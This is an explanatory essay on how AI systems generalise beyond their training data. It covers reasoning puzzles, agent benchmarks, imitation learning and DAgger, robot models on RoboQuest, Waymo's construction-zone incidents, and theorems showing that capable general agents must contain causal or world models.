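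When the training data included three of the four possible pairs of operations, the models were right on 100% of new examples of those pairs but only 0.01% of examples of the fourth. On the fourth pair, they wrote the correct reasoning and then the wrong answer, so a plausible chain of thought is poor evidence that the answer is right. A right answer is also poor evidence that the model followed the steps it was asked to follow. Models trained only on "change the letters, then move the first one" got every answer right when the order was reversed, because both orders give the same result, but the reasoning they wrote was always wrong.

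Changes in length and format caused errors too. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to make four. An extra meaningless symbol in the question also lowered accuracy.

This design rules out contamination, which no test of a large commercial model can do with certainty. But the setting is very narrow. With two operations and three pairs, the training data contain little evidence that operations combine freely, and in the experiments on images and artificial languages, networks handled new combinations much better after seeing a wide variety of others. In the letter puzzles, too, the models quickly learned the missing pair after fine-tuning with a tiny amount of data from it, around 0.015%.

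Zhao and colleagues also give a theorem that bounds the test error by the sum of the training error, 2BΔ and a term for sampling error. B is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. Once Δ reaches one half, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss and so doesn't rule out any level of test error. Δ is 1 for a completely new pair of operations, so the theorem is consistent with failure in such cases but doesn't predict it.

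The researchers saw similar trends after fine-tuning two pretrained models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the puzzles. This result is weaker support than it appears, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of solutions damaged generalisation in the card game. It also doesn't show how the same models would reason about an unfamiliar problem without the fine-tuning.

### Agents with new combinations and longer jobs

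Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*, tested how pretrained models handle new combinations and greater length on more realistic tasks. They built simulated online services, such as flight booking and restaurant reservation, and trained models to use several together. In one example, the right time for a dinner reservation depends on when the flight lands. They first trained the models with SFT on 800 single-service examples, then with RL on 2,154 tasks that involved more and more services.

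The researchers then tested combinations of services that had occurred separately in training but never together. Training raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model by 28 points on familiar combinations and 16 on new ones. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the gains were 30 and 24 points. Most of the benefit carried over to new combinations, unlike in the letter puzzles.

Practice on single services alone was not enough for tasks that combined them. After RL on single-service tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model met all of a task's goals and constraints in 0% of the cases examined, compared with 8.3% after RL on combined tasks. Single-service training also left it less likely to use the output of one step correctly in a later one.

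No training task required more than 14 actions, yet both models also improved on tasks requiring 16 to 18 actions and on tasks requiring 24 to 28. A model with 1.7 billion parameters got worse on the longer tasks late in training. The scores measure the share of checks passed, so a model can score well and still book the wrong hotel. Yu and colleagues therefore say their results don't establish that models can reliably complete much longer tasks or work with entirely new services.

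Long tasks are harder for RL because a single reward at the end gives little indication of which action went wrong. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Error Frontier*, look for the point where an agent starts to struggle. They resample its choices at uncertain steps and pick the step where the resampling most increases support for another action over the one it took. The agent then reviews the run and writes a short rule, such as checking the requested colour before choosing a product. Further training brings the choices it makes without the rule closer to those it makes with the rule. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 93.6% of simulated household tasks in the familiar part of a benchmark and 91.8% in the unseen part. The small gap is encouraging, but both parts belong to the same simulated world.

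### Updating the model on the test problem

So far, training has ended before the test begins. In test-time training, the model's parameters change again when a new problem arrives. Suppose a puzzle shows three pairs of grids, each with an input and its transformed output, and asks for the output of a fourth input. The system can make a temporary copy of the model and take a few training steps on the three pairs:

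θ′ = θ − η ∇ Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for the parameters and η for the size of a step. It can create more training pairs by rotating the grids or swapping their colours. The copy with parameters θ′ then answers the fourth question, and the system discards it. In-context learning uses the same three examples but leaves θ unchanged.

Many problems come without solved examples, so some methods use only the new inputs. One adjusts the model to make its predictions on those inputs more confident, which can help if the model is already mostly right. But if a pedestrian detector gives a half-buried shape in the snow a 40% chance of being a person, the adjustment pushes that figure towards zero, whether or not somebody is there. Domain adaptation has the same limit, since unlabelled images can't show which of two labelling rules is correct. According to *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm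 for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), such methods work for mild shifts but can't supply missing knowledge.

### Searching, running code and checking

A system can also turn an unfamiliar task into a more familiar one without changing its parameters. No training text covers yesterday's election, but if a search adds a news report to the prompt, the model only has to read it. A model that makes mistakes when multiplying 20-digit numbers can write a one-line program to multiply them.

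A model that rarely succeeds can still be useful if its answers can be checked. Pass@k is the success rate of a system that makes k attempts and has a perfect checker, such as a complete set of tests for a program. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, such a system would succeed 92% of the time with 256 attempts. The abilities that Yue and colleagues found in the original models are therefore much more useful where answers are easy to check. Even a small error rate in the checker removes much of this benefit. At the same 1% success rate, a checker that accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones will be wrong about half the answers it accepts.

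Wang and colleagues argue that some inputs need outside help however developers adjust the model. They define the reachable set as

{x : some feasible θ′ gives an expected loss of at most ε on x},

where "feasible" means reachable from the current parameters by any practical adjustment. They call the edge of this set the "parameter coverage ceiling". Beyond it, they place questions that depend on private documents or on events after training, and tasks that need exact calculation, such as arithmetic with many digits. They propose systems that diagnose why an input is unfamiliar, choose between responses such as searching and updating the model, act, and check the result.

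Wang and colleagues say in their abstract that they prove the ceiling exists, but their paper only sketches the argument, and they acknowledge that a rigorous version would need a precise definition of "feasible". They call a further proposition, that adding outside resources can only extend what a system can handle, "tautological". For recent events, the obstacle is missing information more than the use of parameters. Developers could train the model on the same news report that a search finds, but this would be slower and more expensive. For calculation, much depends on what counts as the model. Writing out the steps of a long multiplication extends what fixed parameters can compute, but Wang and colleagues count breaking a problem into steps as an action that goes beyond the model.

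They answer seven objections and concede two, one of them only in part. One objection is that larger models will solve the problem, and they reply that a larger model would still lack facts from after its training. They concede in part that outside resources bring new failures, since a search can return the wrong document and errors can build up over many steps. They think such failures are at least easier to detect than a model's false memories, because someone can inspect the retrieved document.

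They also withdraw an earlier claim that their approach includes everything that adjusting the model can achieve, because training on varied data shapes a model before it takes any action, and no later choice can replace that. This limits how far tools can make up for weak generalisation. The model's parameters still determine whether it searches, what it searches for and whether it relies on the result, and these decisions can also go wrong in unfamiliar situations. After training, the 8-billion-parameter CrossEnv model completed only 10.8% of the tasks in an outside test of planning purchases, even though it could call every tool it needed.

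## Acting in unfamiliar situations

A program that steers a car affects what its camera shows next, so its mistakes can take it into situations that are not in its training data.

Suppose the car maker records careful human drivers and trains a network to copy their steering. This is imitation learning, a form of supervised training in which the input is a state (what the agent observes of its situation) and the label is the expert's action. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. The recordings nearly always show the car in the middle of its lane, so they contain few or no examples of steering back after a drift to one side. The developers of ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s, noticed this problem.

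### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad the problem can get. Suppose a policy π acts for T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and J(π) is its expected total cost. Let ε be the policy's average rate of disagreement with the expert π*, counted over the states that the expert visits. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this bound is tight, since the extra cost in some problems does grow with the square of T.

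If ε is 0.01 and T is 100, then T²ε is 100, which means failure at every step. This can happen if the policy always takes a wrong turning in the first of the 100 states on the expert's route but would copy the expert perfectly in the other 99. It disagrees with the expert in only one of the 100 states, so ε is 0.01, but the car never reaches the other 99, and on the wrong road the policy may get everything wrong.

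Fewer steps go wrong if the errors are spread evenly. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step and no recovery after the first one, about 37 steps in a run of 100 go wrong on average. Some mistakes also cancel out. For example, a program can keep track of whether a light is on by updating its own previous answer. One mistake then makes all its later answers wrong until a second mistake corrects them. By a formula that Ross and colleagues quote for problems of this kind, an error rate of 1% leads to about 29 wrong answers in 100, compared with only one if the program were given the correct previous answer each time.

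### Training on the states the learner reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. First the human drives, and the network learns from the recordings. Then the network drives, and the human labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken there. The developers add these examples to the earlier ones, retrain the network on all of them, and repeat. In early rounds the human can sometimes take the controls, because a poorly trained network would otherwise collect many examples from states that a better one would never reach.

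The benefit depends on how much damage a single mistake does. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε in the states that it reaches itself, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

With u = 1, ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 1 instead of 100. If a wrong turn of the wheel can add as much as 3 to the cost before the expert corrects it, the bound is 3. But even the expert can't recover from a mistake that sends the car off a bridge. In such cases u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

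The comparison of 100 with 1 slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε refers to different states in the two bounds. An error rate of 1% is harder to achieve in the states a learner gets itself into than in the middle of the lane. DAgger's guarantee uses the error of the best single policy on all the states collected during training. This error may be high if the network is too small to learn both normal driving and recovery. The proof also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and a convex loss, which deep networks don't have. In experiments, DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

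Language models that learn from worked solutions have a similar problem. During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they learn to produce each step from correct earlier steps, but in use they continue from their own steps, some of which are wrong. Reinforcement learning (RL) also trains models on what follows their own mistakes, which may be another reason it generalised better than SFT in Chu and colleagues' experiments.

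### More levels, more worlds

An RL agent practises in the states it reaches, but it still trains in particular environments and can memorise their layouts. In 2019, OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with almost unlimited computer-generated levels. The researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on new levels.

Agents trained on few levels did well on those levels but much worse on new ones. The gap shrank as the number of training levels grew, but in some games closing it took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once there were enough levels, adding more also raised scores on the training levels, even though the agent practised less on each one. This resembles the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues, in which transformers learned a general method only when they trained on many tasks.

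The new levels in Procgen come from the same generator as the training levels, so in one sense they are in-distribution. The benchmark measures how many levels an agent must train on before it can play others like them. A new kind of game would be a harder test. A high score on new levels doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned the intended goal.

DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, varied the games as well as the levels. A program generated three-dimensional worlds and goals, such as bringing one object close to another, often with other players in the same world. Each agent in the final generation trained on about 3.4 million different tasks. These agents could score at least some points on nearly all the generated test tasks where scoring was possible, and they could take part in hand-designed games such as hide-and-seek.

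AdA, which DeepMind presented in 2023, had to discover some of the rules of its tasks. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touched, and the agent could find this out only by trying. It had several attempts at each new task and a memory that carried over between them, while its parameters stayed fixed. Its scores improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as people's did. This is in-context learning applied to actions, with the agent producing its own examples. It also requires some ability to predict what an action will do, and there are proofs that sufficiently capable agents must encode a world model. But all of AdA's tasks were in one simulator with one set of basic rules, so its success is little evidence of how it would cope in a real kitchen.

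### From web pages to robot arms

Robot developers cannot generate millions of real kitchens for training, and recording robots at work is slow. They therefore often start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it to produce movements. The result is called a vision-language-action model.

RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, wrote robot movements as text. It divided each component of a movement, such as how far the hand moves to the left, into 256 possible values, so a short string of numbers could describe the whole movement. Given a camera image and an instruction, the network predicted this string as it would predict words. While training on robot data, it continued to train on web data so that it kept what it had learned from the web. When asked to pick up the extinct animal, the robot could choose a toy dinosaur. It needed the web data to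 connect "extinct" with dinosaurs and the robot data to grasp a small object.

RT-2 succeeded in about 62% of trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. Training on web pages could help it recognise an object such as a screwdriver, but its movements were still limited to the kinds in its robot data.

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence (2025), was a test of whether such models could work in unfamiliar homes. Its training combined about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework with data from other robots and from the web. The model first predicts the next subtask in words, such as picking up a plate, and then the movements for it. In homes that were not in the training data, it could tidy kitchens and bedrooms, though not reliably. With about 100 homes in the training data, it did almost as well as a model that had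 also trained in the test homes. The number of homes therefore seems to matter in the same way as the number of levels in Procgen. The chores themselves were mostly familiar, so this is better evidence of generalisation to new places than to new tasks.

By 2026, some general multimodal models, which handle both images and text, could control robots without any fine-tuning for the task.

### Robots that have to find things out

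*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder et al., 2026) tested both kinds of system on ten tasks in simulated kitchens. Each task hides something the robot needs to know. In some, the robot has to search cupboards and drawers, in one case in the dark with a lantern. In others, it has to turn cubes over to see which faces are painted, or lift mugs to read the labels underneath. In Puzzle Box, the easiest task, the robot has to slide a series of bolts in the right order, open the lid and take out a tangerine. The robot presses a button when it has finished, and the attempt succeeds only if every part of the goal is complete.

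For each task, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of π0.5 on 500 demonstrations by scripted programs. The test kitchens had colours and materials that were not in the demonstrations, and some tasks also had new arrangements, such as new sequences of bolts. Six general models attempted the same tests without any demonstrations. Each system had 50 attempts at each task.

| System | Success on Puzzle Box | Average success over ten tasks |
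|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 90% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12% | 2.0% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 2% | 0.2% |

π0.5 solved one Puzzle Box in 50 attempts and failed every attempt at the other nine tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar scenes, compounding errors and a lack of memory.

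Poor training doesn't seem to explain the failure, since π0.5's predicted movements on images from the Puzzle Box demonstrations accounted for 96.5% of the variation in the demonstrated ones. The T²ε bound allows a policy to have a small error on the states the expert visits and still fail when it is in control. A Puzzle Box demonstration lasts about 96 seconds on average, and π0.5 plans a new movement every second, so the task needs about as many decisions as the steering example above.

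GPT-6 Astra needed a similar number of decisions, however. On boxes with four or five bolts, it took 85 on average when the bolts were visible and 120 when a cover hid how they blocked each other, and it succeeded about 95% of the time. The number of decisions alone therefore doesn't explain π0.5's failure. Astra may have done better because it could notice that a bolt hadn't moved and try something else, so a mistake set it back only a few steps. The scripts that produced the demonstrations were given the hidden information so that they could move reliably, and they probably produced few examples of recovery from a bad grip, although they did include deliberate failed tries, such as pulling a knob that opens nothing.

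The models also differ in memory. π0.5 chooses its movements from the current camera images and the robot's current position. A closed drawer looks the same whether or not the robot has already searched it, so a policy without memory can easily get stuck in a loop. The general models had a written record of everything they had done during the attempt, along with the latest images.

The general models also had an easier way to control the robot. They chose a target position for the gripper, and a standard controller moved the arm there, whereas π0.5 had to specify the movements 20 times a second. The simulation also paused while the general models worked out their next command, whereas a moving object in a real kitchen, such as a rolling ball, would keep moving. An average attempt by GPT-6 Astra covered about 10 minutes of simulated time but took 54 minutes and cost about $11.

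These advantages weren't enough by themselves. Two smaller open models, both versions of Qwen3.8, used the same controls and failed every full task they attempted, mostly because they controlled the robot badly. The stronger models must therefore have brought some relevant ability from their general training. None of them had trained on RoboQuest's demonstrations, so that kind of practice can't explain their successes. But their training data may have included similar simulated kitchens, since the simulator RoboQuest uses was already public.

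The experiment can't show how much each of these differences contributed. Running π0.5 in the kitchens used in its demonstrations would show how much of the failure came from unfamiliar scenes. Adding a memory, or further DAgger-style training, would test the other two explanations.

Even the best general models failed about three quarters of the time, but poor movement caused only a minority of these failures. When Liu and colleagues gave three of the models the hidden information and tested individual skills, such as picking up an object or turning a cube, the models succeeded in 72% to 81% of tests. In the full tasks, the researchers attributed 38% to 41% of failures to missing evidence and only 19% to 23% to badly executed movements. When evidence was missing, the robot had typically never opened the drawer or box that held the object, even though that container had appeared in its camera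 images at least five times.

Some models were also poor at learning from their own attempts. Covering the bolts on Puzzle Box barely affected GPT-6 Astra, but it reduced Claude Opus 5.5's success rate from 94% to 37%. In about half of those failures, Opus pulled the same blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan. In the mug task, tilting a mug to read its label could spill the balls inside, and a ball that reached the floor could not be recovered. Each kitchen had an empty bowl that could have held the balls safely, but the three models used it in only 2 to 8 of their 50 attempts. Mistakes like losing a ball make u large, because even an expert who took over afterwards could not complete the task.

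GPT-6 Astra also showed a sign of learning during the task. It opened 50% of drawers and cupboards when the researchers tested that skill separately, but 90% of those it tried to open during full tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may have adapted to the controls earlier in each attempt, which would be another case of in-context learning.

### Waymo at a construction closure

Systems that perform very well on average also have problems in rare situations. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways,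 calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The company says there were no collisions or injuries.

KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents on 18 May, and that corrective actions had followed. The changes evidently did not cover the closures the cars encountered in November. Construction zones are hard to cover with examples because each crew arranges its cones, signs and vehicles differently, and an open lane may be full of workers the next day. Still, the fault could lie in a map or a hand-written rule rather than a learned one, so the case doesn't prove that a network failed to generalise.

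Waymo's overall safety record is much better than that of human drivers. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which is 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a similar reduction of 81% over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. It also found 68% fewer crashes of all kinds serious enough that people would normally report them to the police. That reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

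None of these figures covers freeway driving. Waymo's comparison is limited to surface streets because the company has not yet driven enough freeway miles without a human driver for a statistical comparison. Its driverless cars did not use freeways during the period that IIHS studied, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Waymo also says that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its safety record, like the car maker's training set, contains almost no evidence about snow.

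Incidents like those in November would barely change even an average that included freeways. A car that drives into a construction zone without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash. Even if each of the three cars had injured a worker, Waymo's total would have risen only from about 182 injury crashes to 185, and its rate from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles. People working in construction zones would care much more about how often the cars enter closures than about this average.

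Three cars made the same mistake at the same place, which is a particular risk when a whole fleet runs the same software. Human drivers differ, so a confusing row of cones may mislead one driver but not the next. Updates can also change how the whole fleet drives. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT who spoke to Sataua, warns that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so miles driven in earlier years may be a poor guide to how the cars drive now.

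Waymo's cars can request information from a remote worker in difficult or unusual situations. This is somewhat like DAgger's queries to the expert, except that the car has to decide when to request help, and it is unlikely to do so if it mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

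## Why a general-purpose system needs to generalise, and what it must learn to do so

After a self-driving car has an incident at a construction closure, engineers can collect more examples of closures and train on them. They know the car's job and roughly where it will drive. The developers of a general-purpose system know much less, because its users choose the tasks after training has ended.

### More tasks than anyone can list

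Suppose office work consists of 1,000 skills, such as reading a spreadsheet, writing in Spanish or checking a tax rule, and a typical request needs five of them. The number of possible sets of five is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion.

Producing one worked example of each set would take about 260,000 years at one example per second. This estimate leaves out the order of the steps and the contents of the spreadsheet, which also matter. No data set can include all these tasks, so a system that handles most of them can't rely on training examples of each kind.

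The figure of 1,000 skills is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. With 100 skills, there are about 75 million sets, and a web-scale data set might cover many of them. Requests are also unevenly spread. If most people ask for the same few thousand combinations, a system trained on those will satisfy most users. Many other requests split into steps that the system can do one after another, so they require only compositional generalisation. We can conclude from this argument that a general-purpose system needs some generalisation, but not how far beyond its training data it must generalise.

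For agents that take many steps towards a goal, the numbers are larger still. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps, if a goal can be met by any of several sequences. With ten options at each step, there are 1,000 sequences of three steps. Each selection of these sequences defines a different goal, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ goals, a number with 302 digits.

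Even a complete data set would soon be out of date, because governments change tax rules and software companies rearrange the menus in their programs. The system can look up a new rule and add its text to the prompt, but it then has to apply the rule to cases that nobody has worked through.

In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) concludes that an agent meant for many environments should acquire reusable knowledge of objects, physical dynamics and the effects of actions, instead of a separate model for each task. Zhu adds that learning each task from scratch by trial and error may be impractical, because real-world attempts are seldom easy to make and reset.

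### Retraining and specialised services

No training set covers everything, but a developer could retrain the system whenever a new demand appears. This is often sensible. If a hundred thousand customers need help with the same new form, training on a few thousand completed forms is probably safer than relying on generalisation.

In 2019, Eric Drexler proposed a more ambitious alternative called Comprehensive AI Services, in which many specialised services together cover the tasks people want done, without a single general agent. Developing new services is itself a service that AI systems increasingly automate, so the collection grows as demands appear.

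Such a collection would still need to generalise. Each service would meet unfamiliar inputs, as a pedestrian detector does at night. The collection would also need a way to divide an unfamiliar request among its services and combine their results. In the CrossEnv experiments, practice on single services was not enough to learn this. The service that builds other services would face a new problem with every order. Drexler's design therefore moves much of the generalisation from the services to the systems that build and coordinate them. That may well be safer, since the builder can gather data and test a new service before anyone relies on it.

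Retraining also takes time and examples, which aren't always available. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and causes side effects, so the same symptoms may now have different causes. The doctor has to work out the consequences from what they already know about the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms, because they can't retrain by making random decisions and seeing which patients recover.

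### Causal models and interventions

That kind of knowledge is a causal model. It consists of a graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. The probability of any complete situation is the product of these:

P(v₁, …, v_N) = Πᵢ P(vᵢ | direct causes of vᵢ).

An intervention changes a variable from outside. Setting X to x, written do(X = x), removes the factor for X from the product and leaves the other factors unchanged.

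Suppose the car maker's data show that children run into the road more often near ice-cream vans. The vans may attract the children, or the drivers may park where children already play. Both explanations can fit the data equally well, however many images the engineers collect. If the town now bans vans from a street, fewer children will run into the road there under the first explanation, but just as many will under the second. A program that has learned only how often vans and children appear together can't determine how cautious the car should be on that street.

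Richens and Everitt treat distribution shifts as interventions. If the inputs cause the labels, an intervention on the inputs produces covariate shift. If the labels cause the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms, an intervention on the labels produces label shift. A learner that has to adapt to both therefore needs information about which causes which, and labelled examples from a single domain don't generally provide it. Some shifts, such as a change in how people select cases for the data, don't fit the framework naturally.

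### What low regret across many shifts implies

In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent learns which shift has occurred, may observe part of the environment, and then makes one decision. Its regret is the average utility of the best possible policy minus the agent's own average utility.

They proved that if an agent's regret is low for a large enough set of shifts, its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. The model is exact if the regret is zero, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret. The set has to include every "local" intervention, which changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as fixing it or adding a constant. It also has to include every random mixture of these interventions.

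The proof works by finding the shifts at which the best decision changes. Suppose a car is approaching a corner. Slowing down adds 1 unit of time. Driving on adds none if the road stays clear, but 5 units for an emergency stop if a child runs out. The car should therefore slow down if the chance of a child running out is above 1/5.

An observer who knows these costs wants to find p, the chance that a child runs out when an ice-cream van has been placed at the corner. The observer describes to the agent a mixed shift in which a van is placed there with probability q, and otherwise all children are kept off the road. The chance that a child runs out is then qp. When q is 0, the agent should drive on. As q rises, the best decision changes to slowing down when qp reaches 1/5. If the agent's decision changes at q = 0.5, then p must be 0.4.

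The observer then repeats the procedure with the van removed. If the chance of a child is now 0.1, driving on is already best, so the observer mixes in a shift that puts a child in the road. The decision flips when 0.1q + (1 − q) = 0.2, at q ≈ 0.89. The two results, 0.4 with the van and 0.1 without it, show that vans attract children. If drivers had parked where children already played, placing or removing a van would have made no difference. The full proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back through their causes, using the probabilities it has already recovered.

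An imperfect agent's choices reveal p less precisely. If its regret can be as high as 0.1 units, it may choose either action when qp is between 0.18 and 0.22. A flip at q = 0.5 then shows only that p is between 0.36 and 0.44. Halving the regret halves this range. The error can hide weak causal relations, as when a van raises the chance of a child only from 0.40 to 0.42. The theorem also excludes rare, finely tuned environments, such as those where a variable changes how widely the outcomes vary but never their average.

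Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under such shifts, both for the original objective and for any other that depends on the same variables. This may help explain why training on many environments can produce abilities that nobody trained for. An agent can do well in all of them only by learning something equivalent to a causal model, which it could then use for other tasks. But training can't produce the model if the data don't contain enough information to identify it.

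The idea that a good controller must have a model of what it controls goes back at least to 1970, when Conant and Ashby published their "good regulator theorem". Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem proves much less than people often think, since even a controller that takes the same action in every state can satisfy it.

### When nobody tells the agent what has changed

*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, an online commentary, objects that real agents have to discover changes through their senses, whereas the agent in the theorem receives a description of the shift. One of the paper's authors replied that adapting to an unknown shift is harder than adapting to a known one. An agent that can adapt without a description could also adapt when given one, by ignoring it, so the theorem covers that agent too.

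The reply is correct, but low regret is much harder to achieve without a description of the shift. If a shift doesn't affect what the agent observes before its decision, no agent can reliably make the right choice, and the theorem doesn't apply.

An agent that acts for longer can gather evidence about where it is and remember it. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) proved in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that in some cases it has to. Suppose a car may be in France or Britain and comes to an empty road that looks the same in both countries. It should drive on the right in France and on the left in Britain. A program that uses only the current image will behave the same way in both countries, so it will often be wrong in at least one.

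The theorem gives a minimum for how much the car's memory must differ between the two countries. Suppose the car always reaches such a road, choosing the wrong side adds a penalty of 10 units, later penalties are not discounted, and the car's total penalty in each country is within 1 unit of the lowest possible. Its memory must then differ enough for an observer who reads it to name the right country at least 90% of the time. Yamin and colleagues also show that if the memory is good enough to predict how well each action would serve a rich set of one-step goals, an observer can use it to reconstruct approximately what each action does.

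Memory can also help an agent plan in an unfamiliar domain. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an agent that keeps track of how likely it is to be in each possible domain and state, and uses both sets of probabilities to plan.

Richens and Everitt's proof also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment variables that the utility depends on. Labelling an image meets this condition, but steering a car doesn't. According to Yamin and colleagues, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

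### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies a single environment with many goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, P. In this paper, a world model is an estimate of all these probabilities.

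The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning it receives a goal as input and chooses its actions accordingly. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action. A goal of depth n is a sequence of n such subgoals, and a goal may also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might be asked to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to judge which option is more likely to succeed.

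The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time. Suppose this holds for every goal of depth up to n, where n is greater than 1. An observer can then use the agent's choices to calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

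For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at n = 51 and 0.03 at n = 501.

This proof also works by finding the point at which a decision flips. Suppose a kitchen drawer sticks and opens only half the time it is pulled. An observer offers a robot two ways to succeed. It can press a green button and succeed if the drawer then opens on at most k of 25 pulls, or press a red button and succeed if it then opens on more than k. Each pull counts as two subgoals, one for pulling the closed drawer and one for the result, and pressing the button adds one more, so the depth is 51.

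The robot can't affect how often the drawer opens, so its only choice is which button to press. It should press red if k is 5 and green if k is 20. As k rises, the point where the robot switches from red to green shows roughly the typical number of successful pulls implied by its behaviour. With a δ of 0.1, the robot must switch at 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52. The general bound of 0.11 is much looser because the same formula has to work for every P and δ.

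The bound applies even to agents that usually fail. An agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it achieves at least that ratio for every goal up to a depth of 451, the error for P = 0.5 is again at most 0.11.

The bound is less useful for rare events. If a drawer jams on 1% of pulls, the bound for δ = 0.1 and n = 51 is about 0.02, which is larger than the probability of a jam. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions while acting as if the drawer never jams. This matters for systems like driverless cars, where rare events may cause much of the harm.

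Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals up to a depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. The procedure worked well even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents already planned with an explicit world model, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover such a model from behaviour, not that agents trained without one develop it.

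### Why immediate goals are not enough

An agent needs much less knowledge if its goals concern only the next state. Suppose someone asks the robot to open the drawer with its next action. It only has to know that pulling is more likely to work than pushing. It makes the same choice whether pulling works 90% of the time or 20%, as long as pushing works less often.

Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing definite about any single probability. If pulling and pushing were equally likely to open the drawer, either choice would be optimal, whatever that probability was. An observer who sees the robot pull therefore can't rule out any probability. The goals with 25 pulls reveal more because the robot must weigh a high number of successes against a low one for the same action, instead of only comparing two actions.

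A classifier that labels one image at a time also has only immediate goals, so this theorem doesn't apply to it. Richens and Everitt's theorem can apply, because its comparisons come from mixing distribution shifts.

Richens and colleagues conclude that generalising to new domains requires strictly more knowledge than generalising to new goals. Suppose an agent can predict exactly how often vans and children will appear together after each of its actions. It can then plan for any goal in the same town, even if it doesn't know whether vans attract children or children attract vans. It would need to know which is true if vans were banned.

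### What it means to contain a world model

In these theorems, an agent "contains" a world model if an observer can calculate one from its choices. The agent need not have a separate component that predicts the future, or use predictions to plan. *An Illustrated Summary* compares this with a result about betting, which shows how to calculate a utility function from the choices of anyone whose bets are consistent enough. It doesn't follow that the person has such a function in their head. The observer also chooses the causal model's variables, and the agent may not divide up the world the same way.

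A table that lists the right button for every value of k would satisfy the theorem for the drawer. An observer could work out the drawer's probability from where the entries change from red to green, although the table makes no predictions. A developer could have filled in the table by training on each goal separately. The theorem therefore can't show whether an agent's competence comes from generalisation or from coverage.

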